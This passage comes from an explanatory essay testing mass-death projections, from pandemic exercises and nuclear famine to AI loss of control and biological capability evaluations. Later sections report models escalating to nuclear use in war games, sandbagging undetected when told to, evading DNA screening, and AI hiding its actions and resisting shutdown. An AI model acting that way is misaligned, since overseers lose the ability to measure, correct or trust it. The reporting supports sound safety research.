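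The designers chose most of the assumptions that determine that number. *Event 201 Model* (Rivers, 2019) gives an average R0 of 1.7. Half of those infected fell severely ill, and 14% of the severely ill died, for an overall death rate of 7%. The designers also assumed that no vaccine could be available within the first year. Rivers used the model to calculate the timing. She seeded 300 of the world's largest cities with one to four cases each, at an accelerating rate, randomly varied the values slightly between cities, and calculated how the epidemic grew.

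Rivers called the exercise's numbers conservative because they included only severe cases, in 300 cities around the world and 300 in the United States. Nobody with a mild case died in the model, so only the limit on cities affected the death toll. Applying the final-size equation, with the same R0 and fatality rate, to all 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 gives about 370 million deaths, almost six times the exercise's toll. But Rivers also pointed out that the model left out changes in collective behaviour, which tend to slow real outbreaks.

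When COVID-19 appeared three months later, people asked whether the exercise had predicted it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020) said it had not, and that the organisers were not predicting that the new outbreak would kill 65 million people. COVID-19's much lower toll cannot be used to test the exercise's figure, because the invented disease had different properties.

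The death toll in the center's previous exercise, Clade X, was closer to a billion. In May 2018, ten prominent figures played US government leaders facing a disease that a fringe group had deliberately released. Business Insider reported that the designers modelled the group largely on Aum Shinrikyo. The disease killed 150 million people, 15 million of them in the United States, but sources differ on how long this took, and the gap is large for an epidemic that is still growing. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed* (2018) put the deaths "within a year", while Business Insider's *A leading medical institution created a simulation* dated them to 20 months after the outbreak began.

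Eric Toner, who designed the scenario, told Business Insider that such a disease could kill 900 million people if efforts to make a vaccine kept failing. Business Insider also described the invented disease as about as deadly as SARS, which killed roughly 10% of those it infected. These statements are slightly inconsistent, because at that rate the disease could kill at most about 760 million of the 7.6 billion people alive at the time. Killing 900 million would require a fatality rate of about 12% if everyone caught the disease, or about 15% if 80% did.

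The 900 million figure was therefore a conditional remark about a fictional disease, made after an exercise that had ended at 150 million deaths. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X* page lists press coverage of the exercise, including a Toronto Sun headline, "Next pandemic could kill a billion people: researchers". The headline rounded the toll up and left out that the disease was fictional and that the figure assumed a failed vaccine. It appeared eight years before Gates gave the same figure.

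The death toll Gates warned of in 2017 has less support than either exercise. Fortune took its "tens of millions" second-hand from the Washington Post. The prepared text of the speech, *Munich Security Conference* (Gates, 2017), gives a more exact figure of over 30 million deaths within a year. Gates attributed this figure to "epidemiologists" without naming them or a model, so readers cannot separate the assumptions from the results.

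Gates's figure of 30 million deaths was not extreme. It was 0.4% of the world's population in 2017. With an R0 of 2 and no response, a disease would reach that toll by killing only about 0.5% of the people it infected, which is less than Ferguson and colleagues estimated for COVID-19. Gates had said such an outbreak could come within 10 to 15 years. COVID-19 arrived in less than three, and in two years it killed about half as many people as he had suggested could die in one. In the same speech, he asked governments to hold "germ games" to prepare for epidemics, and his foundation later co-hosted Event 201.

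### Ebola in West Africa

Unlike exercises, projections of real outbreaks can be checked against what happened. In September 2014, with Ebola spreading in West Africa, researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected how many cases Liberia and Sierra Leone would have if nobody stepped up the response and communities didn't change their behaviour, for instance by burying the dead more safely. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014) put the total at about 550,000 by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases.

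The two countries reported about 25,000 cases in the whole epidemic, so the uncorrected projection was about 22 times too high. The epidemic killed 11,325 people in West Africa between 2014 and 2016, according to CDC figures cited by the fact-checking site Logically Facts.

The model had done well in the short run. Its estimate for Liberia was 8.8% too high 11 days after its last data from there, and its estimate for Sierra Leone was 7.6% too low after 16 days. But because growth compounds, the January figure depended heavily on how fast cases doubled. Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported 2,914 cases by the end of August, and cases were doubling about every 20 days. Seven more doublings by late January would give around 400,000 cases. If cases had doubled every 40 days instead, the total would have been about 34,000. Meltzer and colleagues recognized this problem and suggested that it might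 be better to limit such projections to about three months.

The researchers also published an alternative projection, in which the epidemic would almost be over by 20 January if about 70% of patients were in treatment units or safely isolated elsewhere by late December. Each 30-day delay in starting that effort would roughly triple the number of daily cases at the peak. Governments had already promised more help, and the researchers wrote that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" as it arrived.

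CDC's *Questions and Answers* (January 2015) attributed its much lower new estimates to treatment units, home care kits, safe burials and large changes in behaviour. That supports the view that people averted the worst case, although CDC took part in the response and so isn't a neutral judge of it. Error may also explain part of the gap. CDC had multiplied reported cases by 2.5 to allow for unreported ones, then lowered the multiplier to 1.5 for Liberia and 2.0 for Sierra Leone. With those multipliers, 550,000 reported cases would have meant roughly 0.8 to 1.1 million actual cases, not 1.4 million. Reporting may have improved in the meantime, or the first multiplier may have been too high.

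Other researchers included the response to the outbreak in their model from the start. *Ebola cases and health system demand in Liberia* let the rates of hospital treatment, infection among health workers and safe burial change over time. Such a model can be used as a forecast, while one that holds those rates fixed mainly estimates how bad an outbreak could get if nobody acts.

### Variant CJD in Britain

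Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD) is a fatal brain disease that people caught by eating beef from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. Doctors identified it in Britain in 1996, after much of the population had been eating such beef for years. Nobody knew how many people were infected or how long the disease took to appear. The few early deaths were consistent with either a small epidemic that was nearly over or the start of a huge one with an incubation period of decades.

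In 2000, researchers projected that variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD) would cause between several dozen and 136,000 deaths over the next 40 years, Ingham (2003) reported for the news agency AFP. By 2003 annual deaths were falling, and *Updated projections of future vCJD deaths in the UK*, by Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues, gave a much narrower range, with a best estimate of 40 further deaths and a 95% prediction interval of 9 to 540. Adding test results from stored appendix tissue raised the best estimate to 100 and widened the interval to between 10 and 2,600. These estimates covered only people with the genetic type shared by all patients known at the time.

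The outcome was close to the low end of the projections. *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK* reports 178 British cases and 232 worldwide up to 2024, and the last known British patient died in 2016. About 120 people had died in Britain by the end of 2002, so fewer than 60 died after the updated projection, well inside both intervals.

It is hard to credit public action with preventing the other 136,000 deaths. Controls on beef did stop new infections, and the epidemic would presumably have been larger without them. But the main exposure came in the 1980s and early 1990s, and the controls were already in place when the projection was made in 2000. The researchers lacked knowledge about people who had eaten the beef long before. The review *Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease* suggests that the epidemic stayed small because the infection doesn't pass easily from cattle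 to humans.

That explanation may be incomplete. A large survey found the abnormal protein linked to the disease in about 1 in 2,000 appendix samples, according to *Estimation of the Exposure of the UK Population*. If the samples represent the whole country, around 30,000 people carried the protein. Fewer than 200 have fallen ill. In the basic multiplication, the share infected may therefore have been fairly large and the share who died tiny, at least so far. Carriers could still have infected others through blood transfusions. Clarke (2007) modelled that route and concluded that large epidemics were "possible but unlikely" and that public health measures had worked, so those measures may have prevented some deaths.

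### Imperial College and COVID-19

On 16 March 2020, Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published what became known as Report 9. They projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if there were no control measures and no spontaneous changes in behaviour, a scenario they called "unlikely".

The projected death toll depended heavily on the fatality rate, whose 95% credible interval ran from 0.4 to 1.4%. Scaling the British toll to those limits gives roughly 230,000 to 790,000 deaths. Raising R0 from 2.4 to 2.6 had much less effect, increasing the British toll only to 550,000.

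Report 9 also projected what would happen if governments acted. Isolating patients, quarantining their households and keeping older people away from others for a few months would halve the deaths. The strictest measures, repeated whenever critical care cases reached a set number, would cut British deaths from 550,000 to between 12,000 and 48,000, depending on that number and assuming an R0 of 2.6. These figures come from the results table in *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, a copy of the report.

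By official counts, COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the United Kingdom and more than 1.1 million in the United States in its first three years. Both tolls are about half of the do-nothing projection, or a little less, and several times higher than the projection for the strictest package. Both countries imposed stricter measures than the halving scenario included, then relaxed them, faced more infectious variants, and vaccinated most adults, so the tolls don't mean that scenario came true.

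In June 2020, Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths* compared deaths in 11 European countries up to 4 May with the deaths a model predicted without interventions. Of the estimated 3.1 million deaths averted, 470,000 were in the United Kingdom, according to NIHR Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020), a summary by the college's biomedical research centre.

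This comparison can't independently confirm Report 9, because its estimate of what would have happened without measures also comes from a model in which people carry on as normal. Ferguson and colleagues had thought it highly likely that people would change their behaviour without any government order. To the extent that they would have, frightened people would have prevented some of the 3.1 million deaths even without lockdowns, by avoiding infection.

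### Wrong or averted?

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, critics tend to call the prediction alarmist, and the forecasters tend to say their warning worked. Both claims can be partly checked. A worst case was averted if the projection's inputs were about right and people then acted differently from what it assumed. The projection was wrong if people acted as it assumed and the deaths still didn't come, or if its inputs were badly off.

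The Ebola projection can mostly be counted as averted, because the model tracked the epidemic closely until the response grew, though unreported cases leave some doubt. The upper end of the vCJD range was wrong, but the range fairly reflected the uncertainty and contained the outcome. The COVID-19 result is mixed. More than a million people died in the United States despite vaccines and long restrictions, so a projection of 2.2 million deaths with no response is hard to call absurd. But both countries did respond, so the exact figure remains untested.

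Gates did not say whether his billion deaths allowed for any response to the disease. If he meant the toll of a disease that spreads unchecked, the table above applies, and with an R0 of 2 the fatality rate would have to be 15%. If he meant deaths that would occur even after governments and frightened people had done what they could, the disease would have to be deadlier or more contagious. If the response halved the toll, roughly as the COVID-19 figures suggest, the unchecked toll would have to be 2 billion, and with an R0 of 2 about 30% of the infected would have to die.

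It is unclear whether a halving is the right guess for such a lethal disease. People would probably take more care to avoid a 30% risk of death than a 0.9% one, and the far deadlier Ebola epidemic ended with less than a twentieth of the projected cases. But Ebola spreads mainly through direct contact with people who are visibly ill or have died, so it is easier to contain than an airborne disease. The fear that makes people avoid each other could also stop nurses, lorry drivers and power station workers from going to work.

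## Other routes to mass death: nuclear war, failed infrastructure and AI beyond human control

AI could also contribute to mass death without any disease. The routes usually discussed are nuclear war, the collapse of power grids and other infrastructure, and AI systems that escape human control. Researchers have modelled the deaths from nuclear war in detail. For a long national blackout, they have some real blackouts that were much smaller and one well-known figure for deaths, and for AI beyond human control they rely mostly on arguments.

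### From soot to famine

Even if a nuclear attacker stopped after killing 100 million people, as Gates once suggested, more people might die after the bombing ended. Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, led a team that estimated how many people would starve if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. When *Nature Food* published the results in August 2022, Xia summed them up in Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine*: "A large percent of the people will be starving."

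The team took the amount of soot each war would produce from earlier studies. They assumed that fires would carry the soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out, and used a climate model to calculate how much sunlight it would block. They put the resulting weather into a model of four major crops (maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat) and the changes in the sea into a model of fisheries. They then calculated how many people each country could feed with the remaining harvest and catch.

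The smallest nuclear war modelled puts 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, cools the world's farmland by up to 1.5°C and cuts crop calories by an average of 7% over five years. The largest puts up 150 million tonnes, cools farmland by almost 15°C and cuts crop calories by about 90% in the third and fourth years.

To estimate the death toll, Xia's team assumed that people eat all stored food in the first year and that international trade stops. In the second year, each country gives as many people as possible 1,911 calories a day, and everyone else gets nothing and starves. In the version below, people also eat half the grain that farmers would normally feed to animals.

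| War | Weapons | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | Deaths from famine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan | 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India and Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
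| India and Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and allies against Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

None of these wars kills a billion people directly, but in the model, 250 bombs the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima (about 15 kilotons) kill almost that many once famine is included. The tolls are based on the 2010 population of the countries studied, 6.7 billion, so a war now would put more people at risk.

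The higher India and Pakistan rows are also doubtful because of the weapons they assume. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that the two countries had about 350 warheads in total in 2025, well short of 500. The yields in their 1998 nuclear tests were also far below 100 kilotons, so the much-quoted toll of more than 2 billion for a war between them assumes larger weapons than either country is known to have tested.

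The tolls also depend heavily on what the survivors do. If trade stopped without any war, with harvests and diets as they were in 2010, about 5% of people, or roughly 350 million, would go without enough food. That is more than the famine toll of the smallest war, which assumes that people eat some of the grain grown for livestock. If countries instead shared food equally, wasted none of it and ate all the livestock grain, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot, a scenario in which 2.5 billion people otherwise starve.

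Equal sharing of food is hard to imagine after a nuclear war, given that more than 700 million people were undernourished in 2020, when the world grew more than enough for everyone. The model also leaves out ordinary adaptation, such as farmers switching to hardier crops, which would save some lives. And it leaves out radioactive contamination and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would increase the death toll.

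### How much soot would rise

The amount of soot is the most disputed number in the calculation. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated the fires from a war with 100 bombs of 15 kilotons, like the smallest war in the table. In their simulation, only about 0.2 million tonnes of soot reached the stratosphere, a twenty-fifth of the 5 million tonnes that Xia's team assumed.

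Before Xia's study came out, Alan Robock and Owen Toon, who both worked on it, argued with other colleagues that Reisner's team at Los Alamos had modelled a suburb with too little to burn and had stopped the simulation too early. Reisner's team ran further simulations with more fuel and stood by their conclusion. In 2020 researchers at another American weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, found that both sides could be right about different cities. In their simulations, smoke from lightly built areas stayed low and soon washed out, while smoke from areas with much more fuel rose high enough to cool the planet for several years.

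Real fires haven't settled the matter. Atomic bombing caused a firestorm in Hiroshima but not in Nagasaki. When Iraqi troops set fire to Kuwait's oil wells in 1991, some of the scientists who had warned of a nuclear winter expected the smoke to affect the climate far away, but it stayed too low. Xia's team points to forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020. Sunlight warmed the smoke from those fires and lifted it high into the stratosphere, where it stayed for months. This is good evidence that soot can rise by itself once it gets high enough, but those fires put up at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount from the smallest war in the table.

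This dispute could determine whether the estimated death toll of the largest war exceeds a billion. If a tenth as much soot rose as Xia's team assumed, the famine would be about as bad as in the second row, and adding the 360 million direct deaths would bring the total to about 1.3 billion. If only one twenty-fifth as much rose as the team assumed, in line with the Los Alamos ratio, famine would kill around 300 million people and the total would be under 700 million. These figures are rough because the Los Alamos ratio comes from small bombs and one kind of neighbourhood, while the largest war would burn many kinds of city with larger bombs.

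### What AI could add to the risk of nuclear war

Xia's death tolls are for a war that has already started, whatever its cause. None of the deaths would count as deaths from AI unless AI made a war more likely or larger, and no comparable model exists for either effect.

Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current AI systems could trigger a nuclear war by accident. During a crisis, AI could amplify the blind spots in leaders' thinking, speed up escalation, and give leaders more information than they can absorb.

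AI could also make a mistaken launch less likely. The United States is modernising its nuclear command systems, and its early-warning systems are already partly automated. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could improve how those systems process and verify signs of a missile launch. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks.

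The step with the best evidence is that warning systems make mistakes. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. A better system should produce fewer false alarms, but it might also make officers less sceptical of the ones that remain.

Suppose, for illustration, that a warning system gives one false alarm every 10 years and that leaders launch in response to 1 in 1,000 of them. An accidental war would then happen once in 10,000 years on average. If AI cut false alarms to one every 50 years, but leaders trusted the improved system enough to act on 1 in 100, an accidental war would happen once in 5,000 years on average, so the more accurate system would double the risk. Nobody knows the true chance that leaders would act on a false alarm, with or without AI.

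War games offer some evidence about how AI behaves in a crisis. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London set language models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises, and in 95% of them at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon. This result is a strong reason not to let such models decide on a launch, but much weaker evidence about a model that only sorts satellite data for human officers. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. If the agreement holds, AI could still influence the advice those humans receive.

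The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, warns in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that countries are already integrating AI into nuclear systems without the frameworks needed to understand and manage the consequences. It wants every nuclear-armed country to review its systems for ways they could fail.

Uncertainty about the chance of war multiplies uncertainty about the death toll. Suppose the yearly chance of a war between the United States and Russia is 0.1% without AI and 0.12% with it. AI then adds a million expected deaths a year if such a war would kill 5 billion people, or 140,000 if it would kill 700 million. Climate scientists can use simulations and evidence from real fires to argue about which toll is closer, but the extra 0.02 percentage points is invented. The true figure could be many times larger, or negative if AI prevents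 more mistakes than it causes.

### The 90% blackout

A power failure kills people by shutting down water pumps, hospitals, fuel stations and refrigeration. AI would most obviously contribute by helping someone hack the computers that run the grid. The UK AI Security Institute has tested whether AI can break into simulated networks, but breaking into a network is only the first step in causing a long national blackout.

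The most widely repeated estimate for such a blackout, that up to 90% of Americans would die within a year, goes back to a July 2008 hearing of the House Armed Services Committee on electromagnetic pulse. This is a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground that could damage electrical equipment across much of a continent. The main witness was William Graham, a physicist who chaired a commission that Congress had set up to study the threat.

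Roscoe Bartlett, a Republican congressman, told Graham he had read a novel before its publication, *One Second After* by William Forstchen, in which a pulse shuts down the country's infrastructure and 90% of the population is dead a year later. Bartlett asked whether this was realistic, and Graham answered, "We think that is in the correct range." He added that nobody had experience of losing the infrastructure of a country with 300 million people, and that about 30 million could probably survive in a mostly rural economy.

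The number came from a novelist, and an expert then agreed that it sounded about right. Later accounts didn't mention the novel. In 2014 James Woolsey, a former CIA director, and Peter Pry, who had worked for the commission, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the commission had "estimated" that up to 90% of the population could die. Graham and Pry gave the figure to another House committee in 2017. By then anyone looking for a source could find a congressional commission, a former CIA director and sworn experts, but they were all repeating the same exchange about the novel.

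Graham's reasoning about a rural economy deserves an answer because it is the only calculation anyone offered. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860, which fits his figure. But in 1900, when very few homes had electricity, it had 76 million, a quarter of the 2008 population. By that standard 75% would die. Neither year is a good guide, because Americans in 1900 had horses, hand tools and the skills to farm with them, which most people now lack. But a country without its grid still has modern seeds, vehicles, medical knowledge and whatever generators it can fuel, and it can repair some of the damage within a year.

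Even if the 90% figure were right, a blackout across the United States would kill a little over 300 million people today, well short of Gates's billion. To kill a billion at the same rate, a blackout would have to cover places where 1.1 billion people live and last long enough in all of them.

### Deaths in real blackouts

Real blackouts have killed a far smaller share of the people affected, but none has been as long or as widespread as the one in the novel.

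| Blackout | Length | Deaths | Share of people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2003 | About a day | 90 | 0.001% |
| Texas, 2021 | Up to several days | 246 | About 0.002% |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | Months | 2,975 | 0.09% |
| The claim from the 2008 hearing | A year | About 270 million | 90% |

The New York figure is Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell's estimate of excess deaths, from *Lights Out* (2012). Officials had attributed only a handful of deaths to the blackout. Most of the extra deaths were from disease, which a coroner wouldn't usually blame on a power failure. The Texas figure is the state's official count for the winter storm that caused the blackout there, and it may be too low for the same reason.

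Puerto Rico is the most informative case. Hurricane Maria destroyed much of the island's grid in September 2017, and restoring power to everyone took almost a year. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in about the first five months. A Harvard team's household survey suggested 4,645 by the end of the year, with a range of 793 to 8,498. Both totals include people the storm itself killed, so they overstate the deaths from lost power.

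The share of people who die in the 2008 claim is 1,000 times the share who died in Puerto Rico. Some of that gap could be real, because ships and aircraft brought Puerto Rico food, fuel and generators from places that still had power. In a blackout across the whole United States, far less help would be available, and deaths could rise steeply once food and clean water ran out. No modern country has gone through that, so researchers can't say at what point that rise would begin. Applying Puerto Rico's death rate to everyone alive gives about 7.5 million deaths. A billion deaths would require a collapse far worse than any real blackout has caused.

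A year-long blackout would probably be harder to cause with a cyberattack than with the pulse in the novel. In December 2015 hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by operating the equipment by hand. Software can also damage machinery, and large transformers can take a year or more to replace. But an attacker would have to destroy many transformers at once, across several separate grids, and keep engineers from working around the damage. AI could help attackers find weaknesses, but there is no evidence yet that it can cause damage on that scale.

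### AI beyond human control

In the routes described so far, a person or government does the killing, perhaps with AI's help or because of its errors. Some researchers worry more about AI systems that pursue their own goals and that people can no longer stop. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that existing systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control. Axios explained that they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The safety report came out early in 2026, and companies have released much stronger models since.

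Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that became known for studying nuclear strategy, asked whether such a system could kill everyone. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists the three routes they examined: nuclear war, engineered pathogens and malicious geoengineering, meaning deliberate damage to the climate. Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are so numerous, adaptable and spread out. They then tried to disprove it by finding such a scenario.

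They concluded that extinction was possible but extremely difficult. Nuclear war looked unlikely to cause it, even if every country fired all its nuclear weapons. A pandemic was the bigger threat, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, but a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave about 800,000 people alive. Damaging the climate enough to cause extinction would take industrial production too large to hide easily. For any of these routes, an AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control over the necessary physical systems, help from people it had deceived or persuaded, and a way to keep itself running without people to maintain it.

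The obstacles that reassured RAND's researchers, such as remote islands and rare immunity, make it harder to kill everyone but hardly matter for a toll of a billion, which would leave more than seven billion people alive. An AI that killed a billion also wouldn't need to survive without human help, because plenty of humans would remain. RAND's finding is therefore close to Gates's own answer about extinction, and it gives no reason to think a billion deaths are impossible. The team also warned that AI could do great damage if people gave it a destructive aim, access to critical systems and the power to make decisions, as The Sociable reported.

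RAND started from possible disasters and worked back to what an AI would need to cause them. AI companies assess the same danger by asking whether their current models are able and inclined to cause a disaster. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discusses misalignment at length, meaning AI pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. The company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted.

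METR, an independent non-profit that tests AI systems, examined that section. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

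Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access when it later assessed a different danger, AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

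METR's overall verdict and Anthropic's main claims give a level of risk rather than a number of deaths, and "catastrophic" can cover a wide range. When Anthropic published its first safety policy in 2023, its examples of a catastrophe were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A billion deaths is more than 100,000 times as many as several thousand. A company could truthfully call the risk of catastrophe "low" if the risk of a billion deaths was far lower, or if most of the remaining risk lay in the worst outcomes. If the risk is called "low" mainly because AI systems have limited abilities, that description is unlikely to stay accurate for long, because AI companies are working to increase those abilities.

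### Does anyone have to name a route?

Some people think studying particular routes misses the point. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long argued that advanced AI could destroy humanity, compare facing such an AI to playing chess against a far stronger opponent. A weak player can be confident that he will lose, even though he can't predict the moves that will beat him, because predicting them all would require being as good as his opponent. On this view, RAND's team could only rule out routes people had thought of, and a more capable adversary would find others.

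This argument is somewhat persuasive. AI models have now found security flaws in code that people had spent years checking and would presumably have called safe. People listing routes to mass death will likewise miss some.

People know that strong chess programs beat weak players, though, because they have watched it happen many thousands of times under fixed rules. There is no such record for a contest between humanity and a more capable machine. The argument about AI also can't be refuted by showing that a particular route wouldn't work, because a defender can reply that the AI would choose another. And actions in the physical world are less reliable than moves in chess, where a piece always goes where the player puts it. Building factories and moving materials also takes time and gives people chances to notice.

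Parts of the argument can still be tested. It depends on AI systems getting better at deceiving people and escaping oversight as they become more capable, and on some of them having aims that give them a reason to try. Researchers can measure those abilities and look for signs of such aims. If models became much more capable for years and neither appeared, even in tests they couldn't recognise as tests, the argument would be weaker.

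No such test can provide a death toll. Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die, because an AI that had beaten humanity would have no need to stop partway. Anyone who estimates a billion deaths from this route would have to explain why the killing ended at 12% of humanity, perhaps because people regained control in time or because the AI pursued a goal that killed only some of them.

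## What tests of AI capability measure

The main evidence on whether AI has made biological attacks easier, as Gates believes, comes from capability evaluations, which test what an AI system can do. The cheapest are sets of exam questions. The most realistic are trials in which people attempt real laboratory work with or without AI, but researchers have run very few. None of these tests estimates how many people would die, but companies use them to decide when an AI system is dangerous enough to need special precautions.

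### Exam questions

The best-known exam in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues published in April 2025. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover laboratory methods and working out why an experiment failed. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones. Virologists with internet access got about 22% right, even on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, then one of the strongest models, got about 44%.

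By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was scoring about 61%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio, a non-profit that helped create the exam, now puts the experts' score at 21.6%. The model did equally well on a revised version that is harder to pass by taking shortcuts, so shortcuts probably don't explain the result. But SecureBio saw no large jump in biology ability. GPT-6.2 Astra scored only about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and did worse on two other exams, one in molecular biology and one in highly specialised biological knowledge.

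A model that scores 61% gets about four questions in ten wrong. Someone who needed ten such answers in a row to be right, and couldn't notice mistakes, would succeed less than 1% of the time. Experienced laboratory workers do notice mistakes and try again. An exam can't show how well a novice would do that, or whether a novice would think of the right question to ask.

Exam scores can be too high because a model remembers a published answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got full marks on a set of known software flaws, but in one task it couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it used a different published flaw that it recalled. Scores can also be too low if a model underperforms on purpose, which GPT-6 Astra could do without detection when OpenAI told it to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, worried about this after the newer model's scores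 on some biology tests slipped slightly, but this was a general suspicion, and he had no evidence that the model had held back.

### Expert probing and simulated work

In expert probing, often called red-teaming, a specialist questions a model freely, without the fixed questions of an exam, and judges whether the answers would help an attacker. OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get ideas for biological threats from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes their conclusion that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats.

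That is only moderately reassuring. The experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialised knowledge. OpenAI's highest level of biological risk involves an expert who wants to create something new, and such a person would ask much better questions. OpenAI also keeps the details secret, for good reason, so outsiders can't check how two people reached their conclusion.

A simulated task tests whether a model can carry out a long piece of work by itself, which no exam does. An outside firm, Sequitur Research, had GPT-6.2 Astra plan and run several weeks of genetic work on harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory, where it had to handle samples, interpret data and recover from mistakes. But software decides whether each simulated experiment works, and the designers assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, which few attackers would have. According to the passages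 Turner quotes, OpenAI hasn't yet decided what result should cause concern.

SecureBio has two simulated tasks of its own. In one, the model rebuilds published AI biology tools from the papers that describe them. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored between 78% and 107% and in some cases beat the published results. In the other, the model tries to get past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. The same version scored about 70%, slightly less than its predecessor.

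These scores measure what the model can do, which may be far more than the public can get it to do. Every version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the full public safeguards refused all the screening requests. An early version without the separate biological filters refused only 2.1% of them, which shows how much can depend on a single layer of protection. OpenAI corrected the problem after SecureBio reported it.

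### The first trials and a critique of them

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the tools they had before, so measuring it requires a comparison group. In an early study by Soice and colleagues in 2023, three groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to explore how someone might carry out a biological attack. The researchers concluded that AI would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible, but they had no comparison group, so they couldn't tell how far the students would have got with a search engine.

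In a 2024 RAND Corporation study, 45 people drew up attack plans, some with AI and the internet and others with the internet alone. The plans made with AI did not score significantly higher. OpenAI ran a larger study with 100 people, half of whom had biology PhDs, and also found no significant improvement from using GPT-4.

In December 2024, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed this work in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and concluded that the evidence didn't support the popular fears. They argued that chatbots gave an attacker little that a search engine didn't, and that information is only an early step, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skills. The specialised AI tools that biologists use were unreliable and took rare expertise to use well. They called for research on the whole process from an idea to physical harm.

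Peppin and colleagues based their claim about search engines on little evidence. A small study that finds no significant difference may have missed a real one, and they themselves criticised the sample sizes. They added that dismissing the danger would be irresponsible.

Their point about the rest of the chain was stronger, though one of the numbers behind it can be interpreted in more than one way. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people have the skills and access to materials that an attack would require. If that is right, most people face a formidable barrier. But 30,000 is still a lot of people, and almost none of them has attempted an attack, so something besides a lack of skill must be preventing attacks.

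### Better plans and better answers

Anthropic ran a small trial in 2025, before it released Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards averaged 63%.

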